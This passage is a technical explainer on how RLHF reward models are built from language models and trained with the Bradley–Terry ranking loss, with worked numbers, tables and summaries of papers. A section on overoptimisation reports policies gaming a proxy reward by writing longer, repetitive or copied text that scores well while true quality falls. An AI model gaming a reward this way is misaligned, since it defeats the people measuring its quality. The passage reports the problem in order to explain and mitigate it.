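# Reward models built from language models and trained with ranking losses: design choices and their effect on RLHF

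## What is a reward model, and what does it do in RLHF?

A reward model (RM) is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and estimates how good the response is, usually as a single number. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models on tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good answer. People compare responses, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The language model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for whatever selects the actions, and here an action is a whole response.

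The method began with simulated robots and Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied it to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. When OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, it said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection.

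### From pretraining to a preference pair

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text, mostly from the web. The pretrained model can continue any text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a pretrained model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", since that extends the pattern.

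Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with this by continuing next-token training on example prompts with good responses, counting only the response tokens in the loss. The resulting SFT model replies that the capital is Paris, and it is the usual starting point for the policy. Contractors wrote the responses in InstructGPT's SFT data, which covered about 13,000 prompts.

Writing a good answer is slow, and people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. In one poem, the fish circles a small bowl and dreams of a vast world. In the other, it has a three-second memory, so every lap feels new. Neither poem is correct or incorrect, and no program could check them, but a reader can say which is better. If a labeller picks the second, the prompt and the two poems, with the second marked as chosen and the first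 as rejected, form a preference pair. The label only compares the two responses, so both may be poor or even wrong.

The reward model takes the prompt with each poem in turn and outputs a score through the reward head, a small layer added to a language model. Suppose it gives the first poem 0.4 and the second 1.2. In InstructGPT's reward model, the difference between two scores represents the log-odds that a labeller prefers one response to the other, so a gap of 0.8 means a 69% chance that the labeller prefers the second poem. The labeller did choose the second, so training with a ranking loss adjusts the weights to widen the gap. After tens of thousands of such pairs, the model can score responses that no person has read.

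The policy can now train without the labeller. It writes a new goldfish poem, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the poem's tokens more probable if the score was better than expected and less probable if it was worse. This greatly reduces the human effort needed. Ziegler and colleagues ran 2 million of these episodes to train a policy, and 5,000 human comparisons were enough for their two style tasks (continuing a passage in a positive or a vividly descriptive way). People preferred the tuned model's continuations to the untuned model's 86% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings on 33,000 prompts, then trained the policy on 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

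### Why people compare and do not grade

In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to score outputs with an absolute number and found that they struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. Scores seem to hold more information than a choice between outputs, but in their tests on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful. Comparisons also avoid the problem of labellers using the scale differently, such as one giving a seven where another would give a five.

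Comparing responses also makes better use of reading time, because a labeller who has understood the prompt can judge several responses to it with little extra effort. Ziegler and colleagues showed labellers four responses at once and asked them to pick the best. Ouyang and colleagues asked for a full ranking of four to nine responses, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Some teams have labellers record how strong the preference is, on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though Lambert notes that they commonly reduce this to a choice between A and B before training the reward model.

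### The training objective

RLHF does not maximise the reward model's score alone. The standard objective is to maximise, on average over prompts x and the policy's own responses y,

r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ]

Here r is the reward model's score, and π(y | x) and π_SFT(y | x) are the probabilities that the policy and the SFT model assign to the response. The average of the log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the SFT model, which measures how much their probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The second term is the KL penalty, and the coefficient β sets its strength.

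The first term pushes the policy towards responses that score well, and the second penalises it for departing from the SFT model. If the policy assigns each token in a 100-token response a probability 10% higher than the SFT model does, the log-ratio is 100 × ln 1.1, or about 9.5. With β at 0.02, the penalty is 0.19 points of reward. The penalty becomes large when the policy favours text that the SFT model would almost never produce.

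According to Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy's responses varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their style tasks it also helped define the task, since labellers judged only style and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. A smaller β lets the policy move further from its starting point to raise the score. The same β can produce quite different amounts of divergence from one run to the next, so in some experiments Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at a target. RLHF had also lowered the models' results on some public language benchmarks, so InstructGPT's final recipe added a term that rewards the policy for predicting pretraining text well.

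Most RLHF implementations still include the KL penalty as of 2026, according to Lambert, but it is not essential. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a training recipe from Nvidia, set the penalty to zero and trained for around 800 steps against a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

### PPO and best-of-N

Both OpenAI teams maximised this objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each finished response. A single score for several hundred tokens gives little information about which of them helped, so PPO trains another network, the value function, to predict at each token how much reward, after the KL penalty, is still to come. The advantage is the reward received minus this prediction. The update raises the probability of a sampled token if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the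 advantage is negative. To limit the size of each step, PPO stops counting a token in the update once its probability has moved past a set ratio in the desired direction since the policy wrote the batch. The value function is usually another full language model. Ouyang and colleagues started theirs from the reward model. They used only 6-billion-parameter reward models, partly because they had found that training at 175 billion could be unstable, which made the larger models less suitable as value functions.

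Many newer systems do without a value function. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced by DeepSeek, the policy generates several responses to the same prompt (Wang and colleagues used eight). Each response's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update therefore depends only on how the scores differ within a group, and if the reward model gives every response the same score, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

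Best-of-N uses the reward model without training the policy. The policy samples N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Each answer takes N times as much generation. Researchers often run best-of-N as a baseline for RLHF because it tests how well a reward model selects responses without the complications of reinforcement learning. It also tends to stay much closer to the original model than PPO does, as measured by KL divergence. If developers then fine-tune the model on the selected responses, the procedure is called rejection sampling.

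### RM accuracy and label noise

The simplest test of a reward model is its RM accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the preferred response the highest score. Guessing scores 50% on pairs. Even a good model cannot approach 100% on ordinary human preference data, because people disagree about which response is better.

InstructGPT's labellers, whom OpenAI had screened and trained, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group who had produced none of the training data agreed 77.3% of the time. When Ziegler and colleagues chose the best of four responses, they agreed in about 60% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance.

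When labellers agree with each other 73% of the time, the highest accuracy a reward model can reach on their labels is probably between 73% and 84%. The limit is about 84% if labellers judge independently and every pair is about equally contentious. Each labeller then sides with the majority view about 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73), so a reward model that always predicted the majority view would be right on 84% of the labels. The limit is 73% if labellers agree completely on some pairs and choose at random on the rest.

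To test whether their reward models generalised to labellers they hadn't been trained on, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained on the choices of four, and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for labellers whose choices were in the training data and 69.6% for the group left out. So the reward models predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would have, and most of what they had learned carried over to new people. An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing the dataset, because accuracy tends to be higher when the pairs have a clearer winner. Wang and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter reward model reached 95.2% on RewardBench, a public benchmark built from such pairs.

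### Proxy reward, gold reward and overoptimisation

A reward model estimates human judgment, and training a policy against it favours any response that scores well, whatever the reason. If labellers slightly preferred longer poems, the reward model may have learned to reward length, and the policy can then raise its score by writing ever longer poems that people don't enjoy.

The proxy reward is what training optimises, normally the reward model's score. The gold reward comes from a better judge, such as a fresh panel of people, and is used to measure true quality. Both usually rise early in training. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. Lambert reports that in bad cases the policy repeats itself, switches language or fills its answers with special characters.

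A version of the problem can be seen even without human raters. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment at Anthropic in which researchers split a preference dataset in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against the first. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second.

Part of the cause is that the policy changes during training while the reward model stays fixed. The reward model was trained on the SFT model's responses, but it has to score text that differs from them. Ziegler and colleagues addressed this by collecting new comparisons as the policy changed and retraining the reward model 19 times. On summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the resulting policy to one trained with a fixed reward model 71% of the time. On the style tasks, retraining made no difference. However, collecting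 new labels doesn't help when the labelling itself is flawed. The summarisation policies mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and labellers liked this, perhaps because some of them used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate.

### Where reward models are used today

Because a learned score can be exploited in this way, developers now prefer automatic checks wherever a task allows them, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running tests on code. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained without a reward model, because every training prompt had such a check. Reward models are still used for open-ended work such as advice, explanation and creative writing, which makes up 56.4% of real use according to a 2025 estimate cited in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026). Wang and colleagues put RLHF first among their reinforcement-learning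 stages, because it made responses less wordy and repetitive, and then used automatic checks for instruction following, mathematics and code. They kept mathematics and competitive-programming prompts out of the RLHF stage, having found that including mathematics lowered performance on a competition benchmark by 2%. At Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (*Rufus-Air*, 2026) instead ran RLHF last of eight stages, to give the policy less time to exploit a learned reward. With an openly available reward model of 8 billion parameters, that stage raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a test scored by another language model, from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a newer alternative for open-ended tasks, called rubric rewards, in which a language model checks a response against a list of written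 criteria and the results are combined into one score.

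## How is a language model turned into a reward model, and why start from one?

A reward model is normally a language model with a different last layer. Ziegler and colleagues borrowed this design from text classification, where OpenAI researchers had shown in 2018 that a pretrained transformer could learn the task once it had a small new output layer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the usual reward model as a transformer that outputs one number, read at the final token.

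### Replacing the output layer

A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. After the last layer, each position in the text has a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers. In a language model, the unembedding layer multiplies the hidden state by a large matrix to produce one number for each token in the vocabulary, and these numbers become the probabilities of the next token.

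A reward model needs only one number, so developers remove the unembedding layer and put the reward head in its place. The head is a single vector of weights, w, and the score is its dot product with the hidden state h at the last token:

r(x, y) = w · h_last

Take a model with a hidden width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Its unembedding layer has 4,096 × 128,256 weights, or about 525 million. The reward head has 4,096. The whole model shrinks from about 8.0 billion weights to 7.5 billion, and all of them except the head come from the starting model. (Some models use one matrix both to read tokens in and to predict them. In those, the matrix stays for the input side.)

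Ziegler and colleagues started the new head with random weights, as did Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI's follow-up on summaries of Reddit posts. The head's scores therefore don't measure quality at first. Training on preference pairs then adjusts the head, and usually the layers beneath it.

### Why the score comes from the last token

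In the transformers used for language modelling, the hidden state at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. The head takes its input from the last position because only that hidden state depends on the prompt and the whole response.

The last token is usually a special end-of-text token, which marks the response as finished. Without it, the last token would be whatever word or punctuation mark ended the response, and the model could not easily distinguish a complete answer from one about to continue. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) added such a token to every sequence and found that it sometimes improved performance.

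Bugs also often occur in handling the end-of-text token. Responses in a batch differ in length, so the software pads the shorter ones with filler tokens, and the code has to find the last real token in each. If it reads a filler position, or drops the end-of-text token from some responses, the head receives a kind of hidden state it was not trained on. A response that hits the length limit has the same problem, because it stops before the end-of-text token. Ziegler and colleagues handled badly ended text outside the reward model, by giving a fixed score of −1 to any summary without a line break between its 55th and 75th tokens.

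### Training the head, an adapter or every weight

Full fine-tuning updates all 7.5 billion weights in the example above. This takes a lot of memory because Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages for each weight, and at four bytes per number those alone take up 60 gigabytes. Full fine-tuning also makes overfitting easy when there are few comparisons, so Ziegler and colleagues made a single pass through theirs.

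Training low-rank adapters takes less memory than training all the model's weights, because only the adapters and the reward head need gradients and optimiser state. This method freezes each original weight matrix W and adds a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so the correction has 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many. But training can then change each matrix in at most 16 independent directions.

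Freezing the transformer and training only the head takes the least compute. This works if the pretrained hidden states already separate good responses from bad ones along a single direction. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan et al., 2026) tested this approach on reward models that judge text about images, built on the Qwen3-VL family, and found that the result depended on the training pairs. With 15,000 pairs from a curated preference dataset, unfreezing the transformer raised accuracy by 11 points, to 61.3%. With pairs made by changing one detail of a correct caption, such as turning a red fence blue, training only the head did as well as full fine-tuning. The existing hidden states seem to represent factual errors clearly, but extracting the mixture of qualities behind an ordinary preference takes more than a new head.

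They also found that a reward head on a frozen model works best when it reads from a layer between 4 and 12 layers below the top, depending on the model. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the best layer beat the last layer by 5.8 points. A likely reason is that the top layers specialise in choosing the next token. The finding matters when only the head is trained. It is not an argument against reading from the last layer in ordinary reward models, because full fine-tuning can repurpose the top layers.

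### Setting the zero point and the scale

The ranking loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so a trained reward model might give typical responses a score of 3 or of −40. Developers therefore usually shift the scores before reinforcement learning begins. Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero, and InstructGPT's developers did the same with the labellers' demonstrations. A positive score then means roughly that a response is better than the average human-written one.

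Ziegler and colleagues also normalised the reward model's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the original language model's responses. Without this step, each retrained version of the reward model could have had a different spread of scores.

The scale has more effect on the policy than the zero point does. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to

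π_SFT(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Adding a constant to every score multiplies all these terms by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to one. Doubling every score is equivalent to halving β, so the policy can move further from its starting point. The zero point still matters when a fixed score is mixed in with the learned ones. A penalty of −1 for a badly ended summary is one standard deviation below average on Ziegler and colleagues' scale, but it would be a high score if typical responses scored −40. GRPO makes the zero point and the scale less important because it normalizes the scores within each group.

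### Reasons for starting from a language model

Ziegler and colleagues started from a language model because the reward model "needs to understand language". A labeller's choice between two summaries may depend on whether one of them confuses who did what. To predict that choice, a network has to interpret the post and both summaries. It is unlikely to learn to do so from comparisons alone, because comparison datasets are far smaller than pretraining datasets. Stiennon and colleagues released about 65,000 comparisons, a large set for the time, while Askell and colleagues pretrained their language models on 400 billion tokens. If a prompt with one response comes to 500 tokens, 5,000 preference pairs contain 5 million tokens, or 1/80,000 of that pretraining data.

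The argument is persuasive, but Ziegler and colleagues did not test it by training the same network from random weights, so their evidence for it is indirect. Their policies for the two style tasks were about equally good with 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 comparisons and got worse only below 5,000. They linked this to an earlier finding that language models can learn to classify sentiment from very few labelled examples, which suggests that the model had already learned most of what it needed in pretraining. Li and colleagues came closer to a direct test by keeping the language model frozen. A head of a few thousand weights on a 32-billion-parameter model scored 6.6 points higher than GPT-4o on one benchmark for judging answers about images, so the information it needed must already have been in the hidden states.

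Starting from a language model is also convenient. If the reward model and the policy come from the same model family, they share a tokeniser, so the policy's tokens can go straight into the reward model. Otherwise the software has to convert them back into text and tokenise it again. The same code can also load, train and distribute both models across machines. These are good engineering reasons, but they do not imply the reward model will judge better, and whether it should start from the policy's own family is a separate question.

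Starting from a language model also has a drawback. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models take on values from their starting models, and that preference training does not easily remove them.

### Why the policy and the reward model have separate weights

If the policy and the reward model start from the same language model, one network with two output layers could in principle do both jobs. Ziegler and colleagues thought this would save computation, because one forward pass could produce both outputs, and might make the reward model harder to exploit, because it could improve along with the policy.

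They tried several times to use one network as both reward model and policy, but could not get it to work. They had at most 60,000 labels for the reward model and 2 million episodes for the policy, more than 30 episodes per label. To keep the shared network good at predicting preferences, they had to go through the labels many times, which made it overfit. They settled on two separate networks, both starting from the original language model. Each time they retrained the reward model, they started again from that original model with a new random head and made one pass through all the labels collected so far.

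Low-rank adapters now offer part of the saving without this problem. One frozen copy of the language model can stay in memory with two adapters, one for the policy and one for the reward model. Training one adapter doesn't change the other's weights.

### Starting the value function from the reward model

Before InstructGPT, Stiennon and colleagues initialized PPO's value function from the trained reward model. This makes sense because a network that can score a finished summary has learned what separates good summaries from bad ones.

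"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" used separate weights for the value function and the policy, which had shared a network in earlier OpenAI work. With shared weights, updates to the value function can partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training, when the value function's predictions are poor and the corrections to them are large. Separate weights take more memory. In the paper's experiments, the policy, reward model and value function were all the same size, and the KL penalty also requires a frozen copy of the SFT model. At 6.7 billion parameters and two bytes per weight, the four networks take up about 54 gigabytes before gradients and optimiser memory.

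A standard reward model is an incomplete starting point for a value function. Its head can produce a score at every token, but the ranking loss uses only the last one. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained reward models on an 80,000-pair dataset and read their scores halfway through each response. An 8-billion-parameter model picked the better response 90.3% of the time from the final token and 52.0% of the time from the middle, barely above chance. A value function that starts from this model inherits useful hidden states, but it still has to learn to predict the outcome from a partial response.

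Nikulkov changed the training so that the reward model learns this too. The new loss adds two terms to the usual ranking loss. The first is the squared difference between the score at each earlier token and the final score:

Σ_k ( r(x, y_0…k) − r(x, y) )²

The final score is a fixed target here, so training moves the earlier scores towards it. Partway through a response, the model's input doesn't include the remaining tokens, so the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average final score over the possible continuations, which is also what a value function estimates. The second term penalises jumps in score between neighbouring tokens.

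At 32 billion parameters, accuracy from the middle of the response rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while accuracy from the final token stayed at about 93.5%. Half a response often contains enough information to judge it, so standard models' low accuracy at that point reflects how they are trained. In one example, a response listing the first ten Fibonacci numbers gave 10 instead of 8. The new model's score dropped sharply at the error and partly recovered as later numbers were correct, while a standard model's scores fluctuated throughout. In PPO, one such model could serve as both reward model and value function, which cut peak memory by 27% and time per step by 19% without reducing the policy's quality.

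### Pretraining on forum votes

Human comparisons are expensive to collect, but existing web data can supply comparisons cheaply. Askell and colleagues trained on such data in an extra stage, called preference-model pretraining, between ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning on human preferences. They used questions and answers from Stack Exchange, comments from Reddit, and Wikipedia edits that had reverted suspected vandalism, with millions of pairs from each source. Votes determined which answer or comment counted as better, and the restored Wikipedia text counted as better than the text it replaced.

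They did not usually train on these pairs directly. If text A had beaten text B, a step called binarisation turned the pair into two new comparisons:

- "GOOD: A" should score higher than "BAD: A".
- "BAD: B" should score higher than "GOOD: B".

Each new comparison has the same text on both sides and differs only in the label. The model learns to recognise signs of quality without having to place A and B on a single scale. When the model was later fine-tuned on a different task, binarisation raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points with 500 fine-tuning pairs and by about 2 points with 5,000, compared with pretraining on the original ranked pairs. Askell and colleagues suggest that a model pretrained on the ranked pairs has to unlearn the forum's ranking before it can learn a new one, and a small experiment on synthetic data appeared to support this.

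The benefit of preference-model pretraining depended on model size and the amount of fine-tuning data. The models tested ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. With 500 fine-tuning pairs, the extra stage clearly improved models above about 1 billion parameters but did not seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, large models still gained, but less. These results are averages over seven tests, and only one, a set of human judgments of summaries, resembles the data used in RLHF. The others cover common-sense reasoning and ethics.

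Four years later, Alibaba's Qwen team repeated the idea on a much larger scale in *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), training models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange. They had first compared sources by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. The Stack Exchange version scored 84.4% on RewardBench, against 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. Pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics forum alone gave 83.3%, so the model learned much that was not specific to a subject. The team says it kept Askell and colleagues' binary approach, but the procedure it describes has no such step and instead trains directly on pairs of answers ordered by net votes.

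More data helped on some kinds of test and not on others:

- On pairs where one response contains a planted error or misses the point, the loss fell steadily with more data at every model size.
- On coding, mathematics, knowledge and instruction following, where one answer is verifiably right, it depended on the size of the model. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six tests and the 1.5-billion-parameter model on none.
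- On subjective preferences, the loss soon stopped falling at every size, and in some cases it rose.

The second result may help explain why developers start from a language model. The smallest model did not learn to recognise correct code or mathematics from fifteen million comparisons, which suggests that training on comparisons mostly draws out knowledge the starting model already has. However, the models also differ in capacity, which could also explain the result.

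Wang, Lin and colleagues attribute the third result partly to style. In the forum data the better answer is usually the longer one, and the model learned this pattern first. Early in training it was right on 82% of pairs where the chosen answer was longer and on only 57% where it was shorter. Accuracy on the second group then rose slowly while accuracy on the first held steady, so the model came to rely less on length. Many crowdsourced and AI-written labels favour longer and more heavily formatted answers, so a model that relies less on length can look worse on them.

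Fine-tuning on ordinary preference data shows how much the extra stage helps in practice. The table compares the 72-billion-parameter model with and without that stage, after fine-tuning on three datasets of different sizes. The first four rows give RM accuracy in per cent. The last row gives another language model's score for the responses that the reward model picked out of 64.

| Test | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
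|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| Code | 60.8 → 69.3 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 72.2 → 73.5 |
| Crowdsourced human preferences | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
| Harmlessness | 69.4 → 70.3 | 69.6 → 68.4 | 60.5 → 60.0 |
| Arena Hard, best of 64 | 88.5 → 89.7 | 89.2 → 90.4 | 90.4 → 90.8 |

The extra stage helps most where preference data is scarce, as Askell and colleagues had found. In mathematics, a reward model trained on 7,000 pairs with the extra stage performs nearly as well as one trained on 800,000 pairs without it. The stage brings no consistent benefit on harmlessness.

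The extra stage also improved the policy. The team trained a 32-billion-parameter policy with GRPO against each of two 72-billion-parameter reward models, one with the extra stage and one without. On internal tests, the extra stage raised the policy's score from 56.6 to 64.5 in coding, from 73.5 to 78.1 in creative writing and from 61.2 to 66.2 in instruction following. General question answering improved by only about one point.

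### Pretraining without votes or labels

Forum votes are still human judgments. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, did without them. Their method, POLAR, trains a reward model to tell whether two responses came from the same language model. They sampled responses to many prompts from a varied pool of models. Each training example has two responses from one model, A₁ and A₂, and one from another, B₁. The loss is

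−log σ( r(x, A₁, A₂) − r(x, A₁, B₁) )

where σ is the sigmoid function. The reward model reads the prompt and two responses together, and it learns to give a higher score when the two have the same source. To do this it has to notice differences in knowledge, skill and style, but it learns nothing about which are desirable. That comes in a second stage, in which people rank three responses to a prompt. The best becomes a reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best as closer to it than the worst. The network itself is conventional: a linear head reads the last layer at a special reward token, and the weights come from InternLM2.5, an existing language model.

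The drawback of this design is that the reward model always needs a reference answer to compare with, even during reinforcement learning, so a person or a stronger model has to supply one for every training prompt. Any comparison with ordinary reward models therefore mixes the effects of the pretraining and the reference. Dou and colleagues separated them by training an 8-billion-parameter policy against three versions of a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The policy averaged 56.5 on 20 benchmarks before RLHF. An ordinary reward model raised this to 59.7, one that also saw a reference to 60.8, and the full method, which adds the pretraining, to 63.2. So about 2.4 points of the 3.5-point advantage came from the pretraining. Fine-tuning the policy on the reference answers left its average at 56.4, so the references alone were not responsible for the gains.

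The version without pretraining did well on tests of preference accuracy, but its weakness appeared only when it was used to train a policy. The pretraining loss also fell predictably with model size, in proportion to N^−0.0425 for models with N between 50 million and 1 billion parameters. On that trend, a model ten times larger has a loss about 9% lower.

Other researchers have tried other ways to make comparisons without annotators. *GRAM-R²* (2025) applies self-training to reward models that write out their reasoning. The model labels unlabelled data and adds its own labels to its training data. According to Li and colleagues, Fan and colleagues trained a text reward model without labels in 2026 by treating the real continuation of a web page as chosen and continuations of other pages as rejected.

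What a reward model learns from free comparisons depends heavily on how the pairs differ. Askell and colleagues tried pairing human-written Reddit comments with model-written ones. On two tests, this worked better than pairing human comments with each other, possibly because both tests contained model-written text. When Li and colleagues trained a head to prefer human captions over a model's captions of the same images, it scored 36% on a benchmark where guessing gives 50%. The captions differed in length and style as well as accuracy, and the head had learned those differences too. Changing a single fact in a caption avoids most of the differences in length and style, but the choice of facts still matters. Two heads trained on different halves of the same edited captions had similar benchmark scores but differed by 6.4 points in how well they detected invented details.

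## How does the pairwise ranking loss work?

Most reward models learn from preference pairs through the same loss, whether the labels come from contractors, forum votes or another model. For a prompt x with a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, the Bradley–Terry loss is

L = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

where log is the natural logarithm and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one, and large when it scores below.

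### From strengths to a loss

The formula comes from a statistical model of contests. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 to rate players in tournaments, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (2026). The model gives each competitor i a positive strength p_i and assumes that i beats j with probability

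p_i / (p_i + p_j)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a player twice as strong as an opponent has a two-in-three chance of winning a game. In reward modelling, the players are responses to the same prompt, and a labeller's choice decides the winner.

A strength has to be positive, but a reward head can output any number. Lambert therefore writes each strength as p = e^r, where r is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r_c then gives

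P(y_c preferred) = e^r_c / (e^r_c + e^r_r) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_c − r_r)) = σ(r_c − r_r)

The same formula follows from a model of how labellers choose. In this model, a labeller's impression of a response equals its true score plus random noise, and the labeller picks the response that made the better impression. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right), the chance of picking y_c is exactly the sigmoid of the score gap, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes. If the noise is normally distributed, the result is a model that Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, which uses the cumulative normal curve instead of the sigmoid. The two curves have nearly the same shape once rescaled.

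The last step is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the observed labels most probable. If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its labels. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum that is maximised by the same weights, and negating the sum gives a loss to minimise. Lambert points out that the logarithm has to come before the averaging, because maximising the average probability is a different objective. The logarithm penalises confident mistakes more heavily. If the predicted probability of a label falls from 10% to 1%, the probability drops by only 0.09, but the loss rises by 2.3, as much as for a fall from 100% to 10%.

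### One pair, worked through

The reward model in the earlier example gave the chosen goldfish poem 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The strengths are e^1.2 = 3.32 and e^0.4 = 1.49, so the predicted preference for the chosen poem is 3.32 / 4.81, or 0.69. The loss is −log 0.69 = 0.371. A model that gave every response the same score would have a loss of log 2, or 0.693, on every pair.

Training moves the scores along the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each score:

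∂L/∂r_c = −(1 − σ(r_c − r_r))
∂L/∂r_r = +(1 − σ(r_c − r_r))

Both have a size of 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. Gradient descent pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down with equal force, and that force is the gap between the label (100%) and the prediction (69%). It depends heavily on how well the model already separates the pair:

| Chosen score minus rejected score | Predicted preference for chosen | Loss | Size of gradient on each score |
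|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.049 | 0.95 |
| −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.171 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.371 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.049 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the pairwise ranking loss as an implicit form of hard-example mining, since training concentrates on the pairs that the model finds difficult. Gradients are larger for pairs that the model ranks wrongly than for pairs with similar scores, where the guide places the largest gradients. If the gap is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, a pair with a gap of −3 produces a gradient about 20 times as large as a pair with a gap of 3. The gradient on each score never exceeds 1 in magnitude, which limits the effect of a single wrong label. However, a wrong label on a pair that the model ranks correctly and confidently produces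 a gradient close to that limit.

The optimiser changes weights, of course, and not scores. For the reward head w, the step is proportional to

(1 − σ(r_c − r_r)) · (h_c − h_r)

where h_c and h_r are the hidden states at the last token of each response. Anything the two hidden states have in common cancels. If both poems are in perfect English, the pair teaches the head nothing about grammar. If the chosen poem is also longer, the difference in length goes into the update along with the difference in quality, because the label does not indicate which one the labeller cared about.

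### What the loss leaves undetermined

Because the loss depends only on score differences within a prompt, each prompt's scores can have their own arbitrary offset. Adding 10 to every score for one prompt and subtracting 3 from every score for another leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged, so preference pairs cannot determine these offsets.

A tournament's scores normally have only one free constant. Fang and colleagues explain that fixing this constant, for instance by making the scores sum to zero, determines all the scores, provided that a chain of games connects every pair of players. Preference data has no such chains between prompts because labellers only compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt is a separate tournament with its own free constant. The network still outputs an offset for each prompt, but that offset depends on the network's initial weights and on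 how it happens to generalise.

A response that scores 2 on one prompt may therefore be worse than a response that scores 1 on another. Best-of-N and reward model accuracy are unaffected, since both compare responses to the same prompt. But filtering a dataset by keeping every response that scores above 2 is unsound. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) similarly argues that Bradley–Terry scores offer no trustworthy threshold for an acceptable answer. Scores from different reward models aren't comparable either. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) converted the scores for each prompt into ranks before comparing how reward models rated the outputs of eight language models.

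In principle, the offsets do not change what RLHF is aiming for, since they cancel in the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. In practice, PPO learns from a small number of sampled responses, and offsets can mislead it. Suppose two prompts have two responses each, with the same gap of 0.8:

| | Prompt 1, better / worse | Prompt 2, better / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 5.8 / 5.0 | −1.2 / −2.0 |
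| Minus the mean of all four | 3.9 / 3.1 | −3.1 / −3.9 |
| Minus each prompt's own mean | 0.4 / −0.4 | 0.4 / −0.4 |

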